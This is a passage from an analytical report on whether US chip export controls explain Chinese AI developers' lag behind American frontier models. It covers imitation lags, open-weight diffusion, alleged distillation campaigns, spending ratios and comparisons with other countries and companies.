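The two highest rates are uncertain. Results for individual scores ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, and the analyst expected 20-fold progress over the next year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold. In a discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, a critic pointed out that developers may have tuned later models more closely to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models shift some computation from training to answering.

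In this model, the controls affect the length of the lag by changing r. Suppose that f is 20 and b is 5, and that the controls cut Chinese developers' compute from a fifth of the leader's to a tenth. Their lag would then be a constant 6 months with the controls and 4.2 months without them. Because imitation would produce a steady lag either way, we can't infer the effect of the controls from a steady lag.

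The length of the lag is not enough either, because a developer with a quarter of the leader's compute and an f of 3 would also trail by six months.

A steady lag is still some evidence that the controls haven't been rapidly shrinking China's share of compute every year. In the example above, each halving of r would add 1.8 months to the lag, unless copying became easier at the same time. Epoch AI weakly guesses that the compute ratio between American and Chinese developers has changed little, and that this is why the capability gap has changed little too.

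Pilz and colleagues explain why cheaper training alone does not close the gap. It lets more developers reach a given capability (the "access effect"), but the leader can use the same improvements to train a better model (the "performance effect").

The follower can still catch up on tasks where performance has a ceiling, such as recognising handwritten digits, which computers have done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. Pilz and colleagues' model is conceptual and does not estimate how many useful abilities have such a ceiling.

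### How quickly have followers caught up?

Reasoning models are the best-documented case. OpenAI announced o1-preview on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model about ten weeks later (*DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding*, 2024) and released R1 on 20 January 2025, just over four months after OpenAI's announcement (Interconnects, *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs*).

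R1 performed about as well as the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released only in December. Epoch AI guesses that o1 took ten times as much compute to train as R1. If that guess is right, the compute needed fell at a rate of more than 600-fold a year, far faster than any rate in the table. Either reasoning must have been unusually easy to copy, or DeepSeek must have been working on it already.

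However, release dates can be misleading. Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced o1's method within about two weeks, but Anthropic did not release its first reasoning model until 24 February 2025, five weeks after DeepSeek released R1. Anthropic had plenty of chips, so export controls do not explain the delay.

Copying took longer in biology. A small academic team that knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design took seven months to come close to matching the program, which Google DeepMind built to predict protein shapes. The team's version scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2.

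Comparisons of open-weight and closed models cover many more cases. In October 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by three months on average, or about 7 points on its index. In May 2026 it put the average since January at four months, or 8 points. Both estimates in months look low. The frontier had recently been rising by about 14 points a year, and at that rate an 8-point gain takes nearly seven months. Kimi K2.6, for example, came out in April 2026, five months after a closed model had beaten its score.

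Other studies find longer lags and disagree about the trend. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. It found that the gap was smallest around R1's release and has grown since. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites external data that put the gap at four to eight months, and says it narrowed over two years. The lag has varied too much to call constant, but it has stayed within the range the simple model allows.

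The open-versus-closed gap also exists between American companies. Meta was following OpenAI even though no export control limited its chips. Its open-weight Llama 3.1 405B came out ten weeks after GPT-4o and scored almost the same, 128.1 against 128.4.

### Who builds on whose models?

Open weights first flowed mainly from the United States to China. The main source was Meta's Llama models, which were some way behind the frontier. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* scored the largest Llama 2 model about half as high as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on a composite of four benchmarks. Jin and colleagues report that Chinese developers used American open models extensively. Anyone who downloaded one got the product of a large training run without needing the chips for it.

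DeepSeek-V3 ended Meta's lead among open-weight models in December 2024. It scored 132.3 on Epoch AI's index, four points above Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored 140.8. An Alibaba model released 11 days earlier scored 145.8, although the margins of error overlap.

Model weights now flow heavily from China to the United States. Jin and colleagues found that American and Chinese scientists engage with Chinese open models at broadly similar rates. Researchers at American companies also mention these models in their papers, but American patents almost never do. Jin and colleagues suspect that legal review and political caution keep such mentions out of patents, so patents probably understate the models' commercial use.

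American open weights may therefore have helped Chinese developers catch up in 2023 and 2024, but they can't explain much of the narrowing in 2026, when China's own open models were already better. Chinese developers could still learn from one another's releases, but American companies could learn from those releases too, which reduces any advantage that openness gives China as a whole.

This source of help may also shrink. Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024, though it releases most of the others. In April 2026, Meta released a strong model, Muse Spark, only as a service.

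### Where copying should stop working

Leading companies have become more secretive. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. The longer version of *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that unpublished methods now spread only through leaks or independent discovery. DeepSeek soon reproduced the abilities of o1, even though OpenAI had not published how it built the model. But this is weak evidence about secrecy in general, because outsiders do not hear about methods that nobody has copied.

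Keeping a model unreleased gives away even less. An announcement may show rivals that a capability is possible, but they can't study the model's answers or train on them. Anthropic's Mythos Preview is the main test of this so far. UK AISI warned that its estimate of a four- to seven-month lag in cyber capabilities did not predict whether open models would reproduce the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3, released three months after Mythos Preview, fell well short of the best American models at cyberattacks.

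K3 was also about 4 points below Mythos Preview's estimated score on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had since scored 166, almost 9 points above K3.

Without large-scale training, a follower may be unable to reach some abilities even if it knows the method well. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* suggests that certain improvements help only in large training runs. GLM-5.2 had a longer lag on UK AISI's network attack than on short cyber tasks, which fits this explanation. But UK AISI could not tell whether such models stall because they lack hacking skill or because they can't sustain a long plan, and its tests do not isolate the effect of model size.

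Moonshot's progress came partly from building a much bigger model, not only from copying. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and scaling01 describes it as the first open-weight model larger than the original GPT-4, which came out more than three years earlier. According to scaling01, American companies are working on models of about 10 trillion parameters, so the size a follower has to match is still growing.

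Passing the leader is harder still, because there is nothing left to copy. Epoch AI thinks a developer with less compute could pass the frontier only by innovating faster, and doubts that such developers do, because testing new ideas takes so much compute. Chinese developers can lead in particular skills, as K3 did when it came first at building web pages. But Moonshot itself said, in a statement Clark quotes, that K3's overall performance still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

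Whether Chinese models are on track to catch up depends on which index is used. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 found that Chinese scores had risen faster than American ones since about autumn 2025, and that the two trends would cross in late 2027 if they continued. A follower that only copied the leader would repeat its curve some months later, not climb faster. Distillation, or a focus on the abilities this index tests, could explain the faster climb. On Epoch AI's broader index, the trends do not cross.

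Epoch AI points out that even a follower that understood a new model on the day of its release would still have to train its own, which might take three months. K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index. If Chinese developers would have remained followers, then by this rough estimate extra chips could have removed only about one and a half to two and a half months of the gap. The controls could explain more only if Chinese developers with more chips would have made some of the breakthroughs first.

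## How much of China's catching up comes from distillation?

Several Chinese developers almost certainly trained their models partly on the answers of American models. How much this helped is much less clear. On a generous reading of the experiments, distillation could have narrowed the gap by several months, as much as the chip controls may have widened it. But nobody has published a measurement of the gain for a flagship Chinese model.

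### What a stronger model can supply

In the strict sense, distillation trains a small model to match the probabilities that a larger one assigns to every possible next word. Companies that sell access to closed models do not reveal those probabilities, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains, so outsiders can train only on the text the models produce. (Interconnects is the newsletter of Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3.) CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, describes four uses for that text. The stronger model can:

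- write new problems and solutions for the weaker one to study;
- spell out its reasoning step by step, for the weaker model to imitate;
- remove errors and duplicates from data the developer already has;
- grade the weaker model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

Distillation lets developers spend less on data and use less of their own compute. American laboratories pay firms such as Scale and Surge to find experts who solve problems and write down their reasoning. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that getting similar material from a model is "vastly cheaper" and nearly as good. Writing and filtering billions of words also takes a lot of compute, and a developer that has Claude do it uses American chips and keeps its own free.

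Distillation can't replace most of reinforcement learning, because a model has to learn from its own attempts and, according to Interconnects, another model's attempts are no substitute. The developer must also build its own varied tasks and reliable automatic checks. Training on another model's reasoning mainly helps a model get started, because it must sometimes succeed before reinforcement learning can strengthen what worked. Beren points out that DeepSeek trained one version of R1 without this help, using reinforcement learning alone, though less efficiently and with slightly odd results. Lambert concludes in *How distillation is used today* that distillation has mattered less as reinforcement learning has grown.

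### Evidence that it happened

Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff, and watched MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) describes a letter of 10 June in which Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges, through almost 25,000 accounts, to operators affiliated with Alibaba.

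In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA jointly accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation in an advisory (summarised in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). The table lists the advisory's allegations alongside Anthropic's counts. The token column uses Lambert's assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) per exchange.

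| Developer | Exchanges counted by Anthropic | Implied tokens | Allegation in the September advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion | Campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion | Extraction of reasoning and reinforcement-learning data |
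| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288–720 billion | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 |
| StepFun | Not in either report | – | Extraction of reasoning and coding ability in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.ai | Not in either report | – | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

Anthropic's counts are minimums, and SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) rightly calls them a provider's allegations that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses. Still, OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns, and all three are unlikely to have mistaken ordinary customers for rivals.

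The accusation about Kimi K3 is weaker. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that "we have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3 (Washington Examiner, *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*). *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports objections from researchers that there was no evidence for this. Anthropic launched Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, and Lambert thinks it probably came too late to affect K3. Moonshot could have learned from earlier Claude models or from OpenAI's. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI alleged the latter in September.

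Chinese diplomats deny all of this. The embassy in Washington called the White House's first accusation, in April, "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. A spokesman dismissed the September advisory as an attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered requests for comment about it. Some Chinese researchers have been more candid. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang of Fudan University saying that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* found Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 that document a deliberate effort to distil advanced reasoning.

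Another defence is that everybody distils, which is true of the technique in general. Anthropic calls distillation "widely used and legitimate", and Lambert's team used it for Olmo 3. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) also describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. The American complaint is about permission, which matters for law and policy but not for the size of the gap, because a model learns just as much from an answer whether or not the seller agreed to provide it.

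### How much capability did it add?

The advisory calls distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models, but counts of exchanges can't establish that. The advisory also objects that DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million training cost leaves out distilled data. But V3 came out in December 2024, so campaigns that began in late 2024 had little time to contribute. DeepSeek may have started earlier. According to Just Security, in 2024 Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large volumes of data from OpenAI's service.

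Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens. By comparison, Olmo 3's developers fine-tuned it to imitate worked examples totaling 20 billion tokens. Lambert thinks the larger amount "could meaningfully improve" a model's later training, but that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect.

A small amount of distilled data can improve a student model a lot when it starts far behind the teacher. DeepSeek showed this when it trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples from R1. Epoch AI estimates that these examples contained roughly 4 billion tokens, not much more than DeepSeek may have got from Claude. No other published experiment comes closer to measuring how much a known quantity of distilled data improves a model.

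| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (school mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

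Epoch AI calculates that an undistilled model would have needed several times as much pre-training compute to match the distilled models on GPQA, and hundreds of times as much or more on MATH. This large gap suggests that neither figure would hold for general ability. Broader evidence is limited. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can cut the compute needed by several times, though probably not by ten.

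If "several times" means three, distillation is worth three to eight months by the earlier conversion from compute to time. This is probably an overestimate for a model like K3.

The students in these experiments were mostly much smaller than their teachers. Distillation can cheaply give a small model abilities that were expensive to develop in a large one. But K3 is itself very large, and Moonshot had to pay for training at that scale whatever data it used.

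American developers can also distill from strong models, including internal models they never release. Distillation narrows the gap only to the extent that training on Claude's outputs improves Moonshot's models more than training on outputs from Moonshot's own earlier models would. Lambert says that developers of open reasoning datasets have found it very hard to switch to the most capable models as teachers, and that a smaller model often works better.

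Finally, a Chinese developer that couldn't distil would still get data from other sources. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects the loss of access to be a temporary setback, because China could build its own industry of paid experts to supply it. That might take a while. One Chinese team told the author it had tried local data vendors and found their quality poor.

However, the known campaigns are only the ones that American companies detected, and the gain in a narrow skill could be larger than the average gain. Distillation may well have shortened the gap by a few months, but the evidence is also consistent with a much smaller effect. Training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, would settle the question. CNAS describes this experiment and expects the training to cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but outsiders have neither the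 model nor the data.

### Fast progress and weak hacking

Without that experiment, analysts have looked for traces of distillation in test scores. Chinese scores on the Artificial Analysis index began rising faster between August and October 2025, by scaling01's estimate, and this may be one such trace. The timing fits, since the advisory dates Moonshot's campaign to mid-2025. The pattern remained after scaling01 corrected for American scores nearing the top of the scale, so that effect alone doesn't explain it.

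But scaling01 doesn't consider this a good way to tell when distillation happened. The pattern could also come from the ease of following, from training aimed at the index's tasks, or from picking out the two fastest-rising Chinese laboratories over a short period. There is little sign of unusual speed on Epoch AI's broader index, where scaling01's trend lines have Moonshot gaining 13.8 points a year and Z.ai 16.2, compared with 14.3 for OpenAI and 18.1 for Anthropic even without Mythos Preview. DeepSeek's alleged distillation campaigns also began before the gap on that index widened during 2025.

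Artificial Analysis has since made its index harder, with more private tests and more demanding engineering and science problems. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) reports that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, now scores 47, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Kimi ranks twelfth, down from fourth on the old version. Much of the earlier catching up was therefore specific to what the old index tested. Training aimed at those skills would produce this result, with or without distillation.

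K3's weakness at cyberattacks is the other supposed sign of distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that Anthropic's safety filters block advanced hacking requests, so answers collected from Claude would contain few examples of advanced hacking. The government testers switched such filters off before testing the American models. A model trained mainly on Claude's answers should therefore be strong in general coding and weak in hacking, as K3 was.

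A developer that cared more about paying customers than about hacking would produce a model with the same strengths and weaknesses. CNAS makes this point about an earlier pattern, in which Chinese models came close to American ones on software bugs but lagged on abstract puzzles. K3 was also far behind in expert-level mathematics, where American models do not refuse to answer questions, so missing demonstrations can't explain all of its weaknesses. In September, Anthropic warned that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos in hacking, according to Ruberry. If so, a Chinese developer reached that level within months, in a field where American models are supposed to refuse to help.

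### A response to the controls or an independent cause?

Suppose distillation now shortens the gap by four months. If Chinese developers distil only because they lack chips, distillation hides four months of the controls' effect, but it hides none if they would have distilled just as successfully without the controls. A crackdown that ended distillation would lengthen the gap by four months in either case, so we still wouldn't know which was true.

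Chip scarcity plausibly encourages distillation. Interconnects describes Chinese labs that have more money than they can spend on chips, so paying to use an American model is one of their few ways to get more compute. Anthropic argues that distillation makes export controls look less effective than they are, because observers mistake capabilities distilled from American models for Chinese innovation.

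But developers that don't face export controls distil too. Beren says his company, the American start-up Zyphra, prefers models to human experts as a source of data because models cost less. Interconnected argues that Chinese companies also distil because they lack data, and notes that the three companies Anthropic named in February were independent laboratories without access to a technology giant's data. That explanation doesn't fit well with the later accusation against Alibaba, which has plenty of data and money and whose alleged campaign was the largest. Alibaba could be the kind of buyer Interconnects describes, with plenty of money but too few chips, or it may just have wanted Claude's coding skill.

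The controls might also have reduced the benefit of distillation. Anthropic says that distilling at scale "requires access to advanced chips", since the developer still has to train on what it collects. With more chips, Chinese developers could have gained more from the same answers. In that case, the controls widen the gap partly by limiting distillation. Distillation could also be hiding some of the controls' effect by narrowing the gap, and nobody has shown which effect is larger.

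The developers' motive can be partly inferred from what they ask for. A company short of compute would outsource routine work that its own models could do, such as cleaning data, while a company short of know-how would ask for things its models do badly. Anthropic says the campaigns concentrated on Claude's most distinctive abilities, such as coding and tool use, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. That looks more like an attempt to learn from a stronger model than to get extra compute. But Anthropic was looking for this kind of pattern, and it may have missed routine data cleaning, which is harder to tell from ordinary use.

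Records of Chinese developers' total use of American models over time would be better evidence. If chip scarcity drives distillation, their requests should have risen after H20 sales stopped in April 2025, and should rise again as the November 2026 rule cuts off rented chips, by more than the release of better American models would explain. The records would have to cover all the American providers. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, reports that Moonshot switched models when OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out, so requests to one provider may fall only because they have moved to another.

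A comparison with developers outside China that have similar budgets and free access to chips would also help. If they take as much of their training data from rivals' models as Chinese developers do, Chinese developers would probably have done the same without the controls. If they take much less, chip scarcity becomes a more likely explanation, although better access to paid experts may also account for the difference.

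## Would talent and money have produced the gap anyway?

Money alone would probably have produced some of the gap. When the controls began, American companies were already buying two to three times as many AI chips as Chinese ones, and a difference of that size could leave Chinese models two to five months behind. But the spending gap has since grown, partly because of the controls, so the two explanations are not wholly separate.

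### Spending before and after the controls

Allen argues that China had enough money, partly on the grounds that leading Chinese companies spent nearly as much on data centres as their American rivals before the controls, a claim he makes in his work for CSIS. Nvidia's sales in China can be used to test that claim. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) puts Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market at 90% before the controls, so its sales there are a good guide to what Chinese companies spent on AI hardware.

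Chinese customers spent about $3–4 billion on Nvidia's data-centre products in the year to January 2023. If American buyers accounted for three quarters of Nvidia's remaining data-centre sales, as IFP assumes for later years, they spent $8–9 billion, about 2.3 to 3 times as much. The true ratio was probably higher, because the Chinese figure includes some sales to other countries and Google also had its own chips. Allen's claim may hold for buildings and ordinary servers, or for particular companies, but it doesn't fit the figures for AI chips.

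By December 2025, the ratio for AI data centres was seven to one, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The two ratios measure slightly different things, but the spending gap has evidently widened a great deal.

The controls caused some of that widening, because companies can't spend money on chips they aren't allowed to buy. Blablová and Rahman report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had placed large orders for the H20 when the April 2025 licence requirement froze them. These companies couldn't simply buy from Huawei instead. Huawei's Ascend 910B, priced at about $16,000, offered as much 16-bit arithmetic per dollar as the $44,000 H100 when both came out in 2022. But Huawei reportedly made only 200,000 910Bs in 2024, when China legally received about a million Nvidia GPUs.

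The controls are unlikely to explain all of the widening of the gap. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025 and that Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026. That round was about 300 times what Z.ai spent on research compute in the year to mid-2025. Better access to chips might have attracted more money to Z.ai, but hardly that much more. The cost of a frontier training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so a company whose budget grows more slowly than that will fall behind even if it can buy any chip.

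The table uses the earlier formula for a follower's lag to convert these spending ratios into rough lags in months. It treats each country as a single developer whose compute is proportional to its spending, and assumes both countries' compute grows fivefold a year. It gives results for two values of f, the yearly fall in the compute needed to repeat a result.

| American spending relative to Chinese | Lag if f is 3 | Lag if f is 16 |
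|---|---|---|
| 2.3–3 times, around the start of the controls | 4–5 months | 2–3 months |
| 7 times, December 2025 | 9 months | 5 months |

The actual gap in the summer of 2026 was four to six months, which fits the higher value of f better. With that value, the initial spending difference accounts for two to three months of the gap, and the growth in that difference accounts for another two to three. The controls caused only part of that growth if American spending would have grown faster than Chinese spending without them. However, the calculation ignores the worse chips that Chinese companies got for their money, which is another way the controls could have widened the gap.

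### Researchers and electricity

Chinese developers can do the same work for less money because they pay their researchers less. Woodward and Rogoyski put research staff at a quarter to a half of the cost of developing a frontier model, and Epoch AI estimates that junior pay is 43–71% lower at DeepSeek than at OpenAI and Anthropic. On these figures, a Chinese laboratory with the same staff and chips would spend 11–36% less. That saving offsets little of a sevenfold difference in investment.

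Low pay also makes it harder to keep good people. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that AI experts move to the countries with the greatest rewards and the most powerful computing infrastructure. If they are right, a shortage of chips gives Chinese researchers another reason to leave, and the controls cause part of any talent gap. But higher American pay would have attracted some of those researchers anyway.

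Electricity can't have caused the gap, because it is one of China's advantages. Its price matters less than its availability. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs costs $3–5 billion and needs 130–180 megawatts, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year's electricity would cost $114–158 million, or about 2–5% of the purchase price.

Plentiful electricity helps more when chips are inefficient. The Ascend 910B uses about 50% more power than the H100 for the same amount of arithmetic, according to Blablová and Rahman's figures. Woodward and Rogoyski cite signs that power, capital and data are replacing chips as the main limits on growth, so China's advantage in electricity may become more valuable. They also cite a survey in which American opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points in four months.

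### Countries that can buy chips freely

American allies are allowed to buy chips that China can't buy, but their best models have done worse than China's. If permission to buy chips were all that China lacked, we might expect these allies to do at least as well.

France has the strongest record among them, thanks to the start-up Mistral. Of the models released in May 2025, Epoch AI scored Mistral Medium 3 at 134.9 and DeepSeek's updated R1 at 141.8. Epoch AI's summer 2026 table, which revises both scores slightly, shows that an American model had passed Mistral's score almost eight months earlier and that one had passed DeepSeek's just over five months earlier. These are minimum lags, because each is measured from the first American model with a higher score.

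Mistral was still well behind in late 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* gives the company's best model, Mistral Large 4, a score of 26 on the new, harder version of the index, and Raschka (2026) recorded the same score on 2 November. The best Chinese model scored almost twice as high.

K-EXAONE, from the South Korean electronics group LG, was the only model from outside the United States and China in a global top ten in January 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *LG Unveils Proprietary AI Foundation Model "K-ExaOne," Ranks 7th Globally*. But Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs K-EXAONE* scores K-EXAONE at 22 and Kimi K3 at 60, though the comparison is somewhat unfair because K3 came out half a year later. LG has since released a 750-billion-parameter successor, listed on Hugging Face's *LG AI EXAONE* page.

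| Index | American model | Chinese model | Model from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2025 | OpenAI's o3: 146.8 | DeepSeek-R1, May update: 141.8 | Mistral Medium 3 (France): 134.9 |
| Artificial Analysis, version 4.1.1 | Grok 4.6: 61 | Kimi K3: 60 | K-EXAONE (South Korea): 22 |
| Artificial Analysis, version 5 | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 47 | Mistral Large 4 (France): 26 |

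Scores can't be compared between rows, and only Epoch AI's scale converts easily into months. Some of DeepSeek's lead over Mistral may also come from tuning for benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively than developers of closed models, and DeepSeek's R1 is open while Mistral's Medium 3 is closed.

Mistral started out much closer to the top, but it lost ground while it was free to buy the best chips. Epoch AI's model pages rank each model at its release. *Mistral Large* ranks the company's flagship third of 43 models in February 2024. *Mistral Large 2 (Jul 2024)* ranks the next flagship fourth of 68, and *Mistral Large 2 (Nov 2024)* ranks its update 11th of 93. *Mistral Medium 3* ranks that model 25th of 115 in May 2025. Third place was less impressive than it sounds, since GPT-4 had been out for nearly a year, and the later ranks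 fell partly because Epoch AI was tracking more models.

A shortage of compute does not explain why DeepSeek overtook Mistral. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2 took about six times as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3. The November version of Mistral Large 2 scored 128.7, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.0 five weeks later. The margins of error overlap, but Mistral clearly got less from its compute. France does not lack researchers either. French Tech Journal's *France’s AI Reality Check* reports that Stanford's AI Index places the country in the world's top five for talent, but far behind the United States and China in funding and models. The top-five place is only a rough guide, because composite rankings of countries depend on how their components are weighted (Haag 2026, *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*).

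The other countries make even weaker comparisons, for different reasons:

- Canada's leading developer, Cohere, sells systems that let companies keep sensitive data in-house, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). That business doesn't require the world's most capable model.

- Japan, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, invests in selected domestic models as a fallback and otherwise relies on international suppliers.

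- The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and has produced the Falcon family of open-weight models. But the October 2023 rules also covered the UAE and Saudi Arabia, so the Gulf states have not had free access to chips.

- The United Kingdom's record depends on who gets the credit for Google DeepMind, the London-based laboratory that develops Gemini. Epoch AI's table from late 2025 credits Gemini to both countries and scores Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, ahead of GPT-5.2 at 152.0. Its later table credits the United States alone. A laboratory with British roots has therefore reached the frontier, but with an American parent's money and chips.

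Woodward and Rogoyski also cite a CNAS index from April 2026 in which the top 50 foundation models all came from the United States or China. That is hard to reconcile with K-EXAONE's seventh place in January, but both lists show that other countries rarely come close to the frontier.

These cases show that unrestricted access to chips is not enough to produce a frontier model. They also show that the United States can lead another country by many months without restricting its chips, so it could have a lead over China even without the controls.

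Free access to chips could still help China much more than it helps Europe. Permission to buy chips is worth little to a country that buys few of them, and the United States and China together control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI. The European Union's planned "gigafactories" would hold about 100,000 processors each, while Colossus 2, a single American data centre, has some 550,000. China has more money to spend on chips than France, and its developers have made better use of the compute they had. Motivation differs too. scaling01 thinks Europe has the money and talent to compete but has shown no meaningful interest in doing so.

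### Why a difference-in-differences estimate fails

These countries might still be useful as a comparison group. A difference-in-differences estimate doesn't require China and France to start from the same place. It takes the change in China's gap and subtracts the change in France's, on the assumption that the two gaps would have changed by the same amount without the controls. If C is China's gap behind the best American model and F is France's, the estimated effect is

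(C<sub>after</sub> − C<sub>before</sub>) − (F<sub>after</sub> − F<sub>before</sub>).

Such an estimate is impossible for the October 2022 rules because Mistral did not exist until 2023. For the October 2023 rule, mid-2024 can serve as "before" and May 2025 as "after". By mid-2024, the rule had not yet had time to affect new models.

| Points behind the best public American model | Mid-2024 | May 2025 | Change |
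|---|---|---|---|
| China (DeepSeek-V2, then R1's May update) | 3.0 | 5.0 | +2.0 |
| France (Mistral Large 2, then Medium 3) | 4 | 11.9 | +7.9 |

The estimated effect is 2.0 − 7.9, or about −6 points. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, that would mean the rule *narrowed* China's gap by about five months, but there are several reasons not to believe this result.

The main problem is the assumption that the gaps would have changed equally without the rule. Mistral was one young company, and its 2025 entry was a mid-sized model. China had several developers, one of which had just learned to build reasoning models. We would expect China to gain on France in those months with or without the rule.

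The estimate also rests on only four scores. The margin of error for Mistral Medium 3 alone runs from 124.9 to 136.5, almost twice as wide as the estimated effect. When Bonnet and colleagues applied this method to trade, they could average over many products and destinations. Including South Korea or Canada would add only one or two developers, with different aims and far smaller budgets.

Finally, the rule may also have affected France. Some of the chips that Nvidia could not sell to China may have gone to European buyers. If so, France does not show what would have happened without the rule.

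### American companies with plenty of chips

Meta and xAI are a better test of what chips alone can do, because both are American companies with very large stocks of chips. Yet each has trailed the frontier by at least as much as Chinese developers have.

Meta nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in July 2024, but then fell behind. Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, had a score that the American frontier had passed almost seven months earlier. Maverick was still Meta's best public model in early April 2026, when the lag reached almost 19 months. Muse Spark then cut the lag to about four months. Meta's access to chips can't explain these swings. Maverick scored the same as DeepSeek-V3 (133.0), and Epoch AI estimates that it took only about two thirds as much training compute. Meta had the chips for a much larger training run, but did not release a model that benefited from one.

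xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has a similar record. It owns Colossus 2, and its Grok 3 had already shown that a huge training run guarantees little. In April 2026, its Grok 4.3 Beta scored 148.9, which put it more than eight months behind the American frontier. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, both released within ten days of it, scored slightly higher, although the margins of error overlap.

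Both companies have since recovered. On 17 July, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) still scored Kimi K3 at 57, ahead of Grok 4.5 at 54 and Muse Spark 1.1 at 51. By September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Meta third among developers, SpaceXAI fourth, Moonshot fifth, Z.ai sixth and Google seventh. Google designs its own AI chips and has one of the world's largest stocks of them, yet it ranked below two Chinese start-ups. Later in the year, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* placed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon just behind Claude Fable 5.2. Changes to the index may explain some of this movement, but are unlikely to explain all of it.

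Management, research choices and release timing can therefore put a developer as far behind its rivals as China is behind the United States. A Chinese developer with all the chips it wanted might have made the same mistakes as Meta.

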